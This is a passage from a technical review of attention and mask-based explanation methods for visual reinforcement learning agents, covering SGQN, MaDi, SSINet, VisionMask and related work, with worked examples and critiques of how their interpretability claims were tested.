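The newer design's precision makes the bright areas easier to locate, but its map gives less reason to believe that the dark areas don't matter, a drawback that Pham and Cangelosi do not discuss. The DeepMind agent adds its cells together, so a faint cell has little effect on the total compared with the bright ones. The newer design leaves every cell in its place and only scales it down. Later layers can therefore amplify a faint cell, as with any soft mask, although a map that changes from frame to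 frame makes this harder.

The researchers added the extractor to Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, and trained it for 50 million frames on each of 57 games.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without attention | 139.8% | 922.4% |
| Attention after overlapping filters | 146.0% | 955.5% |
| Non-overlapping stage only | 133.5% | 896.2% |
| Full extractor | 157.2% | 944.4% |

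The published table has the median and mean the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, because a few very high scores normally pull the Atari mean far above the median. The full extractor has the best median and the second-best mean, but the differences are small and the table gives no error margins. The safest conclusion is that the extractor does not noticeably harm performance.

Pham and Cangelosi also report a higher median for their agent than for DeepMind's on six games, 1,549.7 per cent against 1,513.4 per cent. The agents used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so this comparison shows little about their attention layers.

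The evidence for interpretability is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi note that no standard benchmark exists and say they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate masks for all 57 games. They judged this by looking at the maps themselves, without asking other people to read them or testing whether the policy depended on the bright regions. In a few games, including Tennis, some agents learned to do nothing and their maps blurred, so the researchers ran the training several times.

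They criticise the DeepMind agent because its maps are hard to understand in games such as Boxing, where it plays far better than a human. But a strong agent may rely on things that people do not expect, as the trip wires suggest. A map that always highlights recognisable objects is easier to read, but it could be less faithful for that reason.

In one experiment, they swapped the games of two agents, running one trained on Krull in Hero and one trained on Hero in Krull. The masks still highlighted sensible objects, which they take as a sign that the masks remain reliable in unfamiliar scenes. It could equally mean that the mask highlights any distinct object, whether or not the agent has learned how to respond to it. Randomising the later layers, as Huber and colleagues did with saliency maps, would not distinguish between these explanations, because the mask comes before those layers and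 would stay the same. Covering the highlighted objects and recording the agent's actions would be more informative.

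## Masking the input during training: saliency-guided Q-networks

The attention layers of Mott and colleagues and of Pham and Cangelosi learn from reward alone, which gives an agent little reason to ignore a background that never changes. *Look where you look!* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) adds such a reason with a method called saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN). During training, SGQN computes the agent's saliency map, hides all of the input outside the map's brightest part, and trains the agent to make the same value estimate from what remains. The main aim is to help agents cope with unfamiliar backgrounds, but the researchers also present the result as easier to interpret.

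### How the mask enters training

SGQN extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with two parts. A critic estimates the Q-value of an action, and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Both use the same encoder, a stack of convolutional layers that turns the last three colour frames into features. For a remembered image s and action a, training works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of Q(s, a) for every input value, using guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.
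2. Set the largest gradients to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting mask M keeps the top 5 per cent of values, or the top 2 per cent in tasks where the moving objects are small.
3. Multiply the image by M, and train the critic to give the masked and full images the same value.
4. Blend the original image with an unrelated photograph, and train an extra part of the network to predict M from the blended image.

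The critic already has an ordinary loss, L_Q, which is the squared difference between its estimate and a target made from the reward and the estimated value of the next step. Step 3 adds a consistency loss:

L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

Here E is an average over remembered experience and ⊙ multiplies the image and mask value by value. The critic minimises L_Q + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the new term. Step 4 has its own loss:

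L_SL = E[BCE(P(τ(s), a), M)]

P is the predicted mask and τ(s) is the blended image. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes the prediction more as its probabilities move away from the mask's 0s and 1s.

The mask is used only during training, and even then the agent acts on the full image. SGQN therefore doesn't guarantee, as a hard input mask would, that masked pixels have no effect on the agent's actions. The saliency map also describes the critic, not the actor, so a bright pixel may not affect the agent's choice.

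### One update on four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, one showing a ball and three showing background, and the critic estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of their brightness. The gradient for each pixel is then its weight. If the ball's pixel has the largest weight, a mask that keeps one pixel in four will keep the ball.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight before | Mask | Weight after |
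|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Background 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Background 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Background 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |

The critic gives the full image a value of 0.95 and the masked image 0.60, so the consistency loss is 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Suppose the target is 1.0, λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The consistency loss lowers each background weight by 0.07 and does not change the ball's weight. The ordinary loss raises the ball's weight by 0.02 and each background weight by 0.01, because the estimate was slightly too low. The gap between the two values shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. The estimate for the full image falls to 0.88, which is further from the target, so the next update will raise the ball's weight by more.

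For the prediction step, suppose the network takes the blended image and assigns the four pixels probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of being in the mask. The correct answers are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average cross-entropy is about 0.30. Lowering this loss trains the encoder to keep track of the ball when a photograph partly obscures the scene.

### Video backgrounds, colours and textures

Bertoin and colleagues tested SGQN on five simulated control tasks, including walking, balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup. The agents trained for 500,000 steps against one unchanging background. The researchers replaced this background with video in the easy test, and replaced the ground and shadows as well in the hard test. The maximum score is 1,000.

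SGQN averaged 906 on the easy test and 748 on the hard one. Its closest competitors, SODA and SVEA, also train on images blended with photographs. Both scored 836 on the easy test, but 430 and 468 on the hard one. Plain SAC and two methods that only crop or shift the image scored below 130 on the hard test.

The researchers also trained agents with only one of the two new losses.

| Agent | Training background | Easy test | Hard test | Hard test as share of training score |
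|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

Each loss helps on its own, and together they help much more. Bertoin and colleagues explain this as a virtuous circle, in which the consistency loss sharpens the masks and sharper masks are better targets for the prediction step. They did not compare SGQN with an agent trained on random masks, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on saliency and how much would come from hiding any 95 per cent of the image.

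The evidence on changed colours is mixed. In two robot-arm tasks with new colours and textures, SGQN had the best average. But in one of the three altered settings for putting a peg in a box, it scored −72.0, the worst of the four methods, after scoring 183.9 in training. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025), SGQN averaged 870 and SVEA 895 on the five control tasks with changed colours. SGQN was also slightly behind SVEA in the paper's robot tasks with complex textures, but it drove farther than SVEA in a driving simulator with changed weather.

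Even the video result may be less reliable than it looks. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) reran the easy test on six tasks, and SGQN averaged 778 to SVEA's 845. Much of the shortfall came from one task, standing upright, where SGQN's runs varied widely. SGQN's large advantage on the hard test is specific to video backgrounds, which resemble the photographs it blends into its training images.

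### What the maps looked like

In examples from the hard test, the other agents' bright pixels were scattered over the video, while SGQN's were mostly on the body the agent controlled. The maps were less sharp without the consistency loss. The predicted mask closely resembled the computed one, so an SGQN agent can produce a map as it acts, without a separate calculation.

Training on guided backpropagation might make that method's maps look better without changing much else. Bertoin and colleagues therefore also drew maps with two other methods, one of which covers patches of the image, and found a similar pattern in two tasks. This makes it more likely that the critic really had become less sensitive to the background.

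They call SGQN "intrinsically interpretable from a human perspective" based on example pictures, but they tested no human observers, for example by asking them to predict an action or find a fault from a map. They also chose how much of the image to keep after "a quick visual search", comparing masks at several thresholds by eye. The masks may look sensible partly because the researchers picked a threshold that made them look that way. They do list as a limitation that such maps rest on an anthropomorphic idea of what a visual policy should be.

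Sun and colleagues measured the maps and found that the difference between SGQN and SVEA was smaller than it looks in the pictures. They compared bright pixels with task-relevant ones in the hard test and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the map covers most of the relevant pixels and few others. SGQN scored 0.463 and SVEA 0.462. SGQN did somewhat better on the area under the ROC curve, with 0.862 against 0.833. Sun and colleagues' own method, which applies the consistency loss to altered images too, had an F1 score of 0.566 and an area of 0.908, and it averaged 853 on the hard control test. These scores measure how well a map agrees with a judgement about which pixels ought to matter, which is closer to human-likeness than to faithfulness.

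### Whether training can sharpen a wrong cue

The mask comes from the critic's current saliency, and the critic then learns to rely on what the mask keeps. If the critic starts out relying on the wrong pixels, training could strengthen the mistake. In the four-pixel example, swapping the weights of the ball and the first background pixel gives the ball 0.40 and the background pixel 0.60, so the mask now keeps the background pixel. With the same settings, one update raises the background pixel's weight to 0.63 and cuts the ball's to 0.24.

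Bertoin and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. They argue that an untrained network's saliency is close to random, so the first masks keep pixels spread all over the image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the pixels that remain are usually enough to estimate the value. The ordinary loss also still penalises wrong estimates, whatever the mask keeps.

This answer works for a cue that predicts reward badly. If the background pixel in the example stayed the same while the ball moved, estimates based on it would soon be wrong, and the ordinary loss would shift weight back to the ball. But the answer fails for a cue that predicts reward as well as the right one does. In ordinary Pong, for example, an agent could estimate values about equally well from the ball or the opponent's paddle. The ordinary loss would then do little to favour the ball, and the consistency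 loss would favour whichever had the larger gradient at the time.

The hard video test gives the most relevant result. During training, a walker's shadow moves with its body, so an agent could partly rely on the shadow. When the test replaced the ground and shadows as well as the background, SVEA scored 44 per cent lower than on the easy test, but SGQN scored only 17 per cent lower. SGQN therefore seems to have learned to rely mainly on the body. Without any blended photographs, the consistency loss also doubled the share of its training score that SAC kept. Still, the body is larger than most of its shadows and a more direct guide to the reward, so it probably had the advantage from the start. One would expect the failure in the peg task if training had strengthened a dependence on some colour or texture, but Bertoin and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

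Researchers could test whether SGQN amplifies early mistakes by adding a coloured square to the pole-balancing task and making its height follow the angle of the pole throughout training. They would train SGQN and an otherwise identical agent without the consistency loss, making the square faint for some agents and bright for others. Afterwards, they would move the square independently of the pole. If SGQN does amplify early mistakes, its score should fall further than the other agent's when the square was bright during training, and its saliency map should show a sharp patch on the square. A third agent trained with random masks would show whether saliency caused the difference.

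Suitable environments already exist. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) describes eight tasks in which two parts of the scene are correlated in training but not in testing. In four of them, one of the two parts is irrelevant to the task.

### Masks that the agent keeps while acting

Grooten and colleagues' method, MaDi, always masks the agent's input. A small network computes a soft mask and multiplies the image by it before the image reaches the actor and critic. This network has no loss of its own and learns from the critic's errors. It adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for SGQN's extra parts. The researchers also tried hard masks but found them more difficult to train.

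MaDi's masks don't come from a saliency map, so they avoid SGQN's particular loop, but reward alone was not enough to train them. On the hard video test, MaDi averaged 183 without blended photographs, hardly better than the 175 of plain SAC. With them, it averaged 664, compared with 481 for SVEA, which uses the same photographs without a mask. Grooten and colleagues had expected this. A background that never changes causes the critic no errors, so nothing trains the network to hide it. The photographs make irrelevant pixels vary, so hiding those pixels improves the critic's estimates. A misleading cue that survives the blending would still reach the agent.

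*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) computes the mask from a depth camera, which records distance and not colour, so new colours and lighting in the scene should leave the mask much the same. The mask's values can reach exactly zero, which removes the colour information at those pixels. In one example of a robot lifting a cube, the mask let through 16 per cent of the image in both an easy and a hard test, while MaDi's let through 76 per cent in the easy test and 54 per cent in the hard one.

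Across four robot tasks, each tested in its training setting and three altered versions, DeGuV averaged 311, MaDi 200, SVEA 196 and SGQN 168. DeGuV also trains its encoder to give similar features to the original and altered versions of an image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Pham and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with example masks, some from a real robot, but report no test with human readers.

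A mask can also follow a fixed rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) keep the objects in Atari frames and hide the rest, and report better robustness to new disturbances. This removes background cues before training begins but leaves misleading objects in place, so the opponent's paddle in Pong would remain as visible as the ball.

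### Gaze on the Prize

Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, use differences in reward to decide where an agent should concentrate. A small network takes the encoder's features and outputs five numbers that define a single ellipse: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for its tilt. The agent multiplies the features by a Gaussian weight that is highest at the centre and falls to 61 per cent of its peak at one standard deviation, 14 per cent at two, and about 1 per cent at three.

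The training signal comes from comparing similar scenes that turned out differently. The method stores up to 100,000 sets of features, each with the return, or total reward, of its episode. It picks one set as an anchor, finds the 16 most similar, and selects one with a higher return than the anchor and one with a lower return. After applying the spot to all three, it computes

L = max(0, D(anchor, higher) − D(anchor, lower) + 0.5)

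where D is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the weighted features. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero only when the lower-return scene is at least 0.5 further away than the higher-return one. The stored features don't change, so the only way to reduce this loss is to move or reshape the spot. Suppose a robot is pushing a block, and two scenes differ mainly in the block's angle. A spot on the table gives almost identical features for both, while a spot on the block separates them.

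The rule is somewhat arbitrary because it always draws the anchor towards the better outcome. If an anchor has a return of 40 and two neighbours have returns of 39 and 90, the loss treats the one at 90 as the closer match. A second loss term keeps the spot from shrinking to a point or spreading over the whole image.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each setting. With the PPO algorithm, the method reached 50 per cent success at poking a cube with a peg in 2.52 times fewer steps than training without attention. In a task with a T-shaped block, the spot alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.17, and adding the comparison of returns raised that factor to 1.87. Only the full method passed 50 per cent success at setting a peg upright. The gains on simple tasks were small.

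The extra computation slowed each step, but in the T-block task the full method still reached 50 per cent success in 80 per cent of the usual time. When the researchers applied the comparison in every second or fourth round of training, the method took about 15 per cent longer than the agent without attention.

In a version of the T-block task with random clutter, the spot alone did worse than no attention, but the full method learned the task. This is good evidence that comparing returns helps an agent ignore irrelevant objects. It is weaker evidence that the comparison helps with misleading ones, because objects placed at random don't predict success. A cue that correlated with success would separate good outcomes from bad as well as the true cause does, and the spot could land on that cue instead.

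Lee and colleagues describe the spot as explainable and show that it stays concentrated while a less constrained attention map scatters. However, a single ellipse looks concentrated whatever the agent has learned. Its shape makes it easy to read, but they did not ask observers to use it, nor did they move objects inside and outside the spot to see which ones changed the agent's actions. The spot's edge is also less exact than it appears, as with other attention over convolutional features. They acknowledge that one spot cannot cover two distant places, as a robot with two arms might need, and that the method has little to learn from when most episodes earn the same reward.

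### Agents from 2026

Several newer methods train the attention with a signal other than the agent's own saliency. *TaskSense* (2026) adds an attention map to a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe. It also trains the network to infer which action the agent took. In a simulated cheetah running task, the attention focused on the legs, but it became diffuse when the researchers removed the action-inference loss. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) uses a separate network to predict a mask from the image and a written instruction, then trains the robot policy's attention to match it. The policy's early mistakes cannot affect such a mask, but the policy can still be affected by errors in it.

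*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* stays closer to SGQN. It reports that agents trained without task rewards often attend to irrelevant regions, yet it takes its masks from the same kind of value function. As a safeguard, it also trains the encoder to help predict the next state and the action taken, from both masked and full images. In a standing task, this made the value estimates agree again with the rewards the agents earned.

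Seeker, the method in *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), has a loop like SGQN's. After an initial period, it cuts its own attention map down to a box and trains the attention to match the trimmed version. The researchers found that unless the learning rate started low and rose gradually, the first updates could create strong attention biases that made it harder for a stable region to form. Without random images blended into the input, attention after 10,000 updates was noisy and fell on spurious visual artefacts.

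## Fitting a mask to a trained agent: SSINet and VisionMask

To explain an agent that has already been trained, researchers can leave its policy unchanged and train a second network to mask its input. For each frame, this network learns to hide as much of the image as possible while keeping the policy's action the same. The part left visible serves as the explanation. Masking the input during the agent's own training, as SGQN does, doesn't suit this purpose because it changes what the agent learns.

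### How SSINet learns a mask

Shi, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced such a method in 2020, the self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet). It needs no hand-labeled frames because it uses the policy's own actions as labels. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies*, a summary from Duckietown, the robotics-education platform whose driving simulator the researchers used, describes two stages. The researchers first train an agent with a standard algorithm such as PPO, SAC or TD3. They then freeze the agent, reuse its encoder, and train a decoder to turn the encoder's features into a mask the same size as the image.

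The training objective has one term for behaviour and one for the size of the mask. For a frame s, a policy π and a mask m, it can be written as

L = ‖π(s) − π(s ⊙ m)‖ + α‖m‖₁

The first term measures how much the action changes when the policy receives the masked frame. The second adds up the mask's values; without it, the network could leave the whole frame visible. α weights changes in the action against the size of the mask.

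Changing α can change what a viewer sees even when the policy stays the same. Suppose a driving agent steers left by 0.12. A mask that shows all the lane markings covers 30 per cent of the frame and leaves the steering at 0.12. A mask that shows only the right-hand line covers 10 per cent and changes the steering to 0.15. If the loss is the change in steering plus α times the average mask value, then at an α of 0.1 the larger mask has a loss of 0.03 and the smaller one 0.04, so training favours the larger. At an α of 0.2, the losses are 0.06 and 0.05, so training favours the smaller.

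Shi and colleagues judged the masks with two measures, the feature overlapping rate and the background elimination rate. Put simply, these are the share of task-relevant pixels that the mask shows and the share of the background that it hides. Suppose 500 of a frame's 10,000 pixels belong to relevant objects, and the mask shows 400 of those and 950 background pixels. The overlapping rate is then 400/500, or 80 per cent, and the elimination rate is 8,550/9,500, or 90 per cent. Even with both rates this high, about 70 per cent of the visible area is background, because background makes up 95 per cent of the frame.

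Someone also has to decide which pixels are relevant. A faithful mask for the Breakout agents that read hint pixels would score badly on both measures if the labeller counted only the ball, paddle and bricks as relevant.

### Playing from masked frames

The 2020 work applied SSINet to several Atari games and to Duckietown, where a car follows a road using one camera. Shi and colleagues used the masks to explain why agents did well or badly, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Some of the same researchers ran a more demanding test in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They let agents play whole games while receiving only the masked frames, and compared SSINet's approach with perturbation and gradient maps used as masks.

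| Game | SSINet's approach | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Playing a whole game is a harder test than matching actions on recorded frames, because one wrong action can lead the agent into situations absent from the recordings. The comparison is less fair to the other maps, because their brightness measures sensitivity and they were not designed to be multiplied into an image.

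### Lane markings in Duckietown

In Duckietown, SSINet's masks highlighted the left and right white lines and the yellow line between them, which looks like what a careful driver would watch. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one at a time and measured the trained agent's return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line.

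They argue that matching actions causes the problem. An agent learns to earn reward, and steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same collision and earn the same reward. A mask that has to reproduce the exact angle may therefore include details that make no difference to how well the agent drives. They instead train the mask so that the policy earns the same reward from the masked frame as from the full one. The simulator does not provide a gradient from reward back to action, so they train the mask network itself by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for any difference in reward.

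These masks mostly highlighted the right white line, and the left one when no other line was in view. To check that the change of target caused this difference, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a mask to match actions, and the yellow line became prominent again. In the three Atari games, agents scored about as well with the reward-matching masks as with SSINet's approach.

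Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line "redundant", and it was redundant for the agent's return. But the line may still have affected the steering. The actions from masked and full frames agreed less well on a road without the line, and better on a road with two extra yellow lines. The researchers suggest that the line helps to fix the car's position. If so, the mask correctly showed what determines the exact action, and was misleading only as a guide to what the agent needs to drive well. Placing the car at the same points on roads with and without the line, and recording the change in steering, would have settled whether the line affects steering.

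Matching rewards also has a weakness. In most frames of Pong, every action earns zero at the next step, so a blank mask would match the reward perfectly. Comparing rewards over several steps reduces this problem. In Duckietown, a ten-step version highlighted the white lines further ahead. The researchers accept that action-matching masks are better for predicting an agent's next action, and suggest using both kinds of mask.

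### A region can be sufficient without being used

If a policy takes the same action on the masked frame, the visible region is sufficient for that action, at least on that frame and with that filler in the hidden part. This does not imply that the policy was using the region.

Suppose a driving agent obeys the traffic light only when there is no car ahead. When there is one, the agent brakes if that car's brake lights are on and otherwise drives on. If the car ahead is braking at a red light, the agent brakes because of the car. A mask that hides the car and shows only the traffic light also makes the agent brake, since it now receives an empty road and a red light. The traffic light takes up fewer pixels than the car, so the size penalty favours this mask. A viewer would conclude that the agent stops for red lights, but it would drive through one if the car ahead did so without braking.

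A mask showing only the braking car would also have preserved the action. Likewise, in ordinary Pong, a mask showing only the ball or only the opponent's paddle may be enough to reproduce an agent's moves, regardless of which one the agent normally follows.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, separate three kinds of sufficiency for classifiers, which differ in what may appear in the hidden part:

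- A baseline sufficient region keeps the answer the same when one fixed filler replaces everything else.
- A probabilistic one keeps it the same for most fillers drawn from some distribution.
- A robust one keeps it the same for every filler within a set range.

In the driving example, the traffic light is sufficient when the filler is an empty road, but it is not robustly sufficient if the range of fillers includes a car driving on, because the agent would then follow that car. The braking car is robustly sufficient, since the agent brakes behind it whatever the traffic light shows. A stricter test would have found the right cue here, but SSINet tests only one filler. Robust sufficiency is much harder to check. Bassan and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest baseline sufficient region is NP-complete for common neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. A trained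 mask network gives a quick approximation, with no guarantee that its region is the smallest.

Experiments on image classifiers show that one image can contain several sufficient regions. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a classifier's original confidence. For 80 per cent of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Some images had two or more such groups with no patch in common, but the published figures are inconsistent about how many images did. One table implies about 18 per cent, while another gives an average of 1.87 groups per image, which would require a much higher percentage.

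People learned little about a classifier from explanations that showed only one region. Shitole and colleagues gave 60 students ten pairs of partly covered images and asked which image in each pair the classifier would recognise more confidently. Students who saw one of two ordinary types of saliency map averaged 5.4 or 5.3 correct answers, depending on the type, when guessing would give 5. Those who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions, with the drop in confidence as each patch disappeared, averaged 8.6. The diagram had an advantage because it showed the effect of covering patches, which the questions tested. The group's later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), adds that people who saw the ordinary maps were slightly less accurate than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because the maps drew attention to a single region.

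### VisionMask and the actions not taken

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan et al., 2024; IJCAI 2025) presents VisionMask, a mask network that takes the rejected actions into account. Zuo and colleagues argue that a good image classifier usually gives the wrong labels probabilities near zero, whereas an agent may only slightly prefer the action it takes. The features that favour the alternatives are therefore also informative.

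For each frame, VisionMask produces one mask for each of the agent's possible actions. It uses a standard image-segmentation network, which assigns a value to every pixel. For each mask, the policy receives two versions of the frame. One keeps what the mask selects and covers the rest with filler, and the other does the reverse. The policy is frozen, so training changes only the masks.

Let a be the action the agent chose, and let zᵢⱼ be the policy's logit for action j when it receives the frame masked for action i. Apart from a constant factor, the contrastive loss is the sum of

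L_pos = −log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zₐⱼ) )

L_neg = −log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢₐ) )

L_pos is small when the policy, given the mask for the chosen action, scores that action above the others. L_neg is small when the masks for the other actions give the chosen action less support than its own mask does. Suppose an agent chose left over right. With the mask for left, its logits are 3 for left and 1 for right, and with the mask for right, its logit for left is 2. L_pos is then about 0.13 and L_neg about 0.31. Most of the loss comes from the mask for right, which still contains evidence for going left, so training will remove some of that evidence.

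This answers "why not right?" less well than it may seem to. On a frame where the agent went left, the mask for right only has to avoid supporting left, which a blank mask might do. It doesn't have to make the policy go right. L_neg also compares raw logits from different frames, so raising every logit equally in the left-masked frame would lower L_neg without changing the action probabilities there.

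The objective has two more terms. One favours masks for which the policy gives all actions similar probabilities when it receives the unselected part of the frame. The other keeps the average mask value near a chosen target, 0.1 in the best-performing setting. Zuo and colleagues describe this target as a maximum and want masks for rejected actions to be able to shrink to zero, but the published formula also penalises averages below it.

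The term for the unselected part addresses one of the problems in the driving example. If the mask shows only the red light, the policy still brakes confidently when given the rest of the frame, because that part contains the braking car. This raises the loss and pushes the mask to include the car. A mask that shows only the car is likewise pushed to include the light. VisionMask is therefore more likely to show both cues, though the size term works against this. However, a mask that shows both still does not reveal that the agent was following the car.

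### Faithfulness, robustness and complexity

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, a three-dimensional shooter called VizDoom and a motorway simulator. They collected between about 9,700 and 20,000 frames with the agent's actions in each, and kept a tenth for the final test. There were five other methods in the comparison:

- the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues;
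- SARFA, which refines that method by discounting effects on irrelevant actions;
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to small image regions;
- RISE, which tries many random masks;
- Explainer, a trained mask network for image classifiers and the closest relative of VisionMask.

They used three measures of faithfulness. Accuracy is the share of frames on which the masked image leads to the original action. Insertion starts with a hidden frame and uncovers its pixels in order, beginning with the brightest in the saliency map, as in the test by Huber and colleagues. It averages the probability of the original action, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and averages the same probability, so lower is better. Each cell in the table gives VisionMask's result, then the best result among the other five methods, in per cent.

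| Environment | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 / 92.2 | 67.6 / 49.0 | 20.4 / 18.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 34.3 / 30.0 | 6.4 / 7.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 62.8 / 59.2 | 17.0 / 18.8 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 18.1 / 17.6 | 14.2 / 14.4 |
| Motorway | 98.1 / 97.6 | 25.8 / 25.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 |

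VisionMask was best on 17 of the 18 comparisons, although many of the gaps are small and the table has no error margins. On the motorway, for example, the difference in accuracy is about ten of 1,993 test frames.

Accuracy is also the measure VisionMask trains for most directly. A map that shows everything would score 100 per cent, and RISE, whose maps are almost uniform, reached 92.6 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. The method of Greydanus and colleagues scored only 16.9 per cent in Super Mario Bros, close to the rate expected from guessing among seven actions, but its maps were not designed as masks. Insertion and deletion are fairer measures because they depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. VisionMask never led by more than two percentage points on deletion, which comes closest to testing whether the agent needs the bright region.

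The robustness score measures how much a map changes when the frame changes slightly, so lower is better. RISE scored best in every environment, at 0.01 to 1.9, as expected for maps that hardly vary. VisionMask scored between 0.2 and 3.89 in five environments but 38.0 in Super Mario Bros. Sparseness, the measure of complexity, is high when a few pixels have most of the brightness. VisionMask scored 80 per cent or more in five environments and 47.8 per cent in VizDoom, where only RISE was less sparse. LIME's maps were the sparsest in most environments but also the least stable.

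Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement over Explainer to the contrast between actions, but the two methods also control mask size differently, and none of the published component tests removes only the contrast. Adding the size term to the other losses raised insertion in Super Mario Bros from 56.5 to 67.6 per cent, so that term explains at least part of the result. Sparseness for what should be the same default version is 82.3 per cent in the main comparison but 62.3 per cent in most of the component tests, which is another reason not to give small differences much weight.

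The researchers also removed highlighted objects from individual frames. In Seaquest, removing a shark made the agent stop firing. In Super Mario Bros, removing a brick wall changed the agent's action, while removing the ground behind Mario did not. These edits go beyond sufficiency by showing that the action depended on the object. However, they are selected examples, and the patch of ground was the only control region.

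### The VisionMask user study

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine frames from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, each with the agent's action and a VisionMask map. According to the main text, participants judged whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, and over 89 per cent found them helpful. According to the longer version of the paper, participants instead answered yes or no to whether the explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding.

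The difference in wording matters because a map can match what a person already believes without teaching them anything. With either wording, the study asked for opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. Every participant saw VisionMask's maps, so the 89 per cent has no baseline from another method, a map that simply outlined the nearest enemy, or no map. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people were often confident in the answers they based on saliency maps, though those answers were mostly wrong.

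The paper's introduction also mentions helping users "calibrate appropriate trust". Testing that would have required frames where trusting the agent was a mistake. The students who judged covered photographs faced a better test, because the classifier's output gave each question a correct answer. A similar test would be easy to run here. Participants could predict, with and without the map, what the agent would do if the shark disappeared, and the researchers could run the policy to check the predictions.

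### Frames the policy never met in training

These methods all feed a frozen policy frames that the game would never render. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls an input out-of-distribution when it does not come from the data the model trained on. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to such inputs may depend partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights, and the explanation then reflects those too.

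The error can go either way. If blacked-out areas disrupt the policy, a sufficient region may appear insufficient, and the mask will grow to include pixels that only make the frame look normal. Shitole and colleagues found signs of this in photographs, where a given number of visible patches explained more images when the rest was blurred than when it was black. They suspect that the sharp edges of the black areas confused the classifier.

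A region can also look sufficient when it contributes nothing. Suppose a Seaquest agent fires whenever it receives an empty frame. A blank mask then preserves the action on every frame where the agent fires. A simple check is to give the policy only filler and count how often it still takes the recorded action. The comparison for VisionMask includes five other methods but no blank mask.

SSINet multiplies the image by the mask, which fills hidden areas with black. This resembles the empty background in Space Invaders, but it leaves black holes in the road scene in Duckietown. VisionMask instead fills hidden areas with the game's background. It takes the background colour from each frame in Super Mario Bros and Enduro, and uses a constant blue for Ms. Pac-Man, black for VizDoom and grey for the motorway. The researchers compared four fillers in Super Mario Bros.

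| Filler | Accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5% | 20.4% | 62.3% |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| Average colour | 97.6% | 54.5% | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9% | 25.0% | 56.6% |

Zuo and colleagues chose the background as the filler because it gave the best balance. Black had the best deletion score, but this may only mean that black pixels disrupt the policy quickly. If they scored each version with its own filler, as their formulas imply, the scores in the table reflect both the quality of the maps and the effect of the filler.

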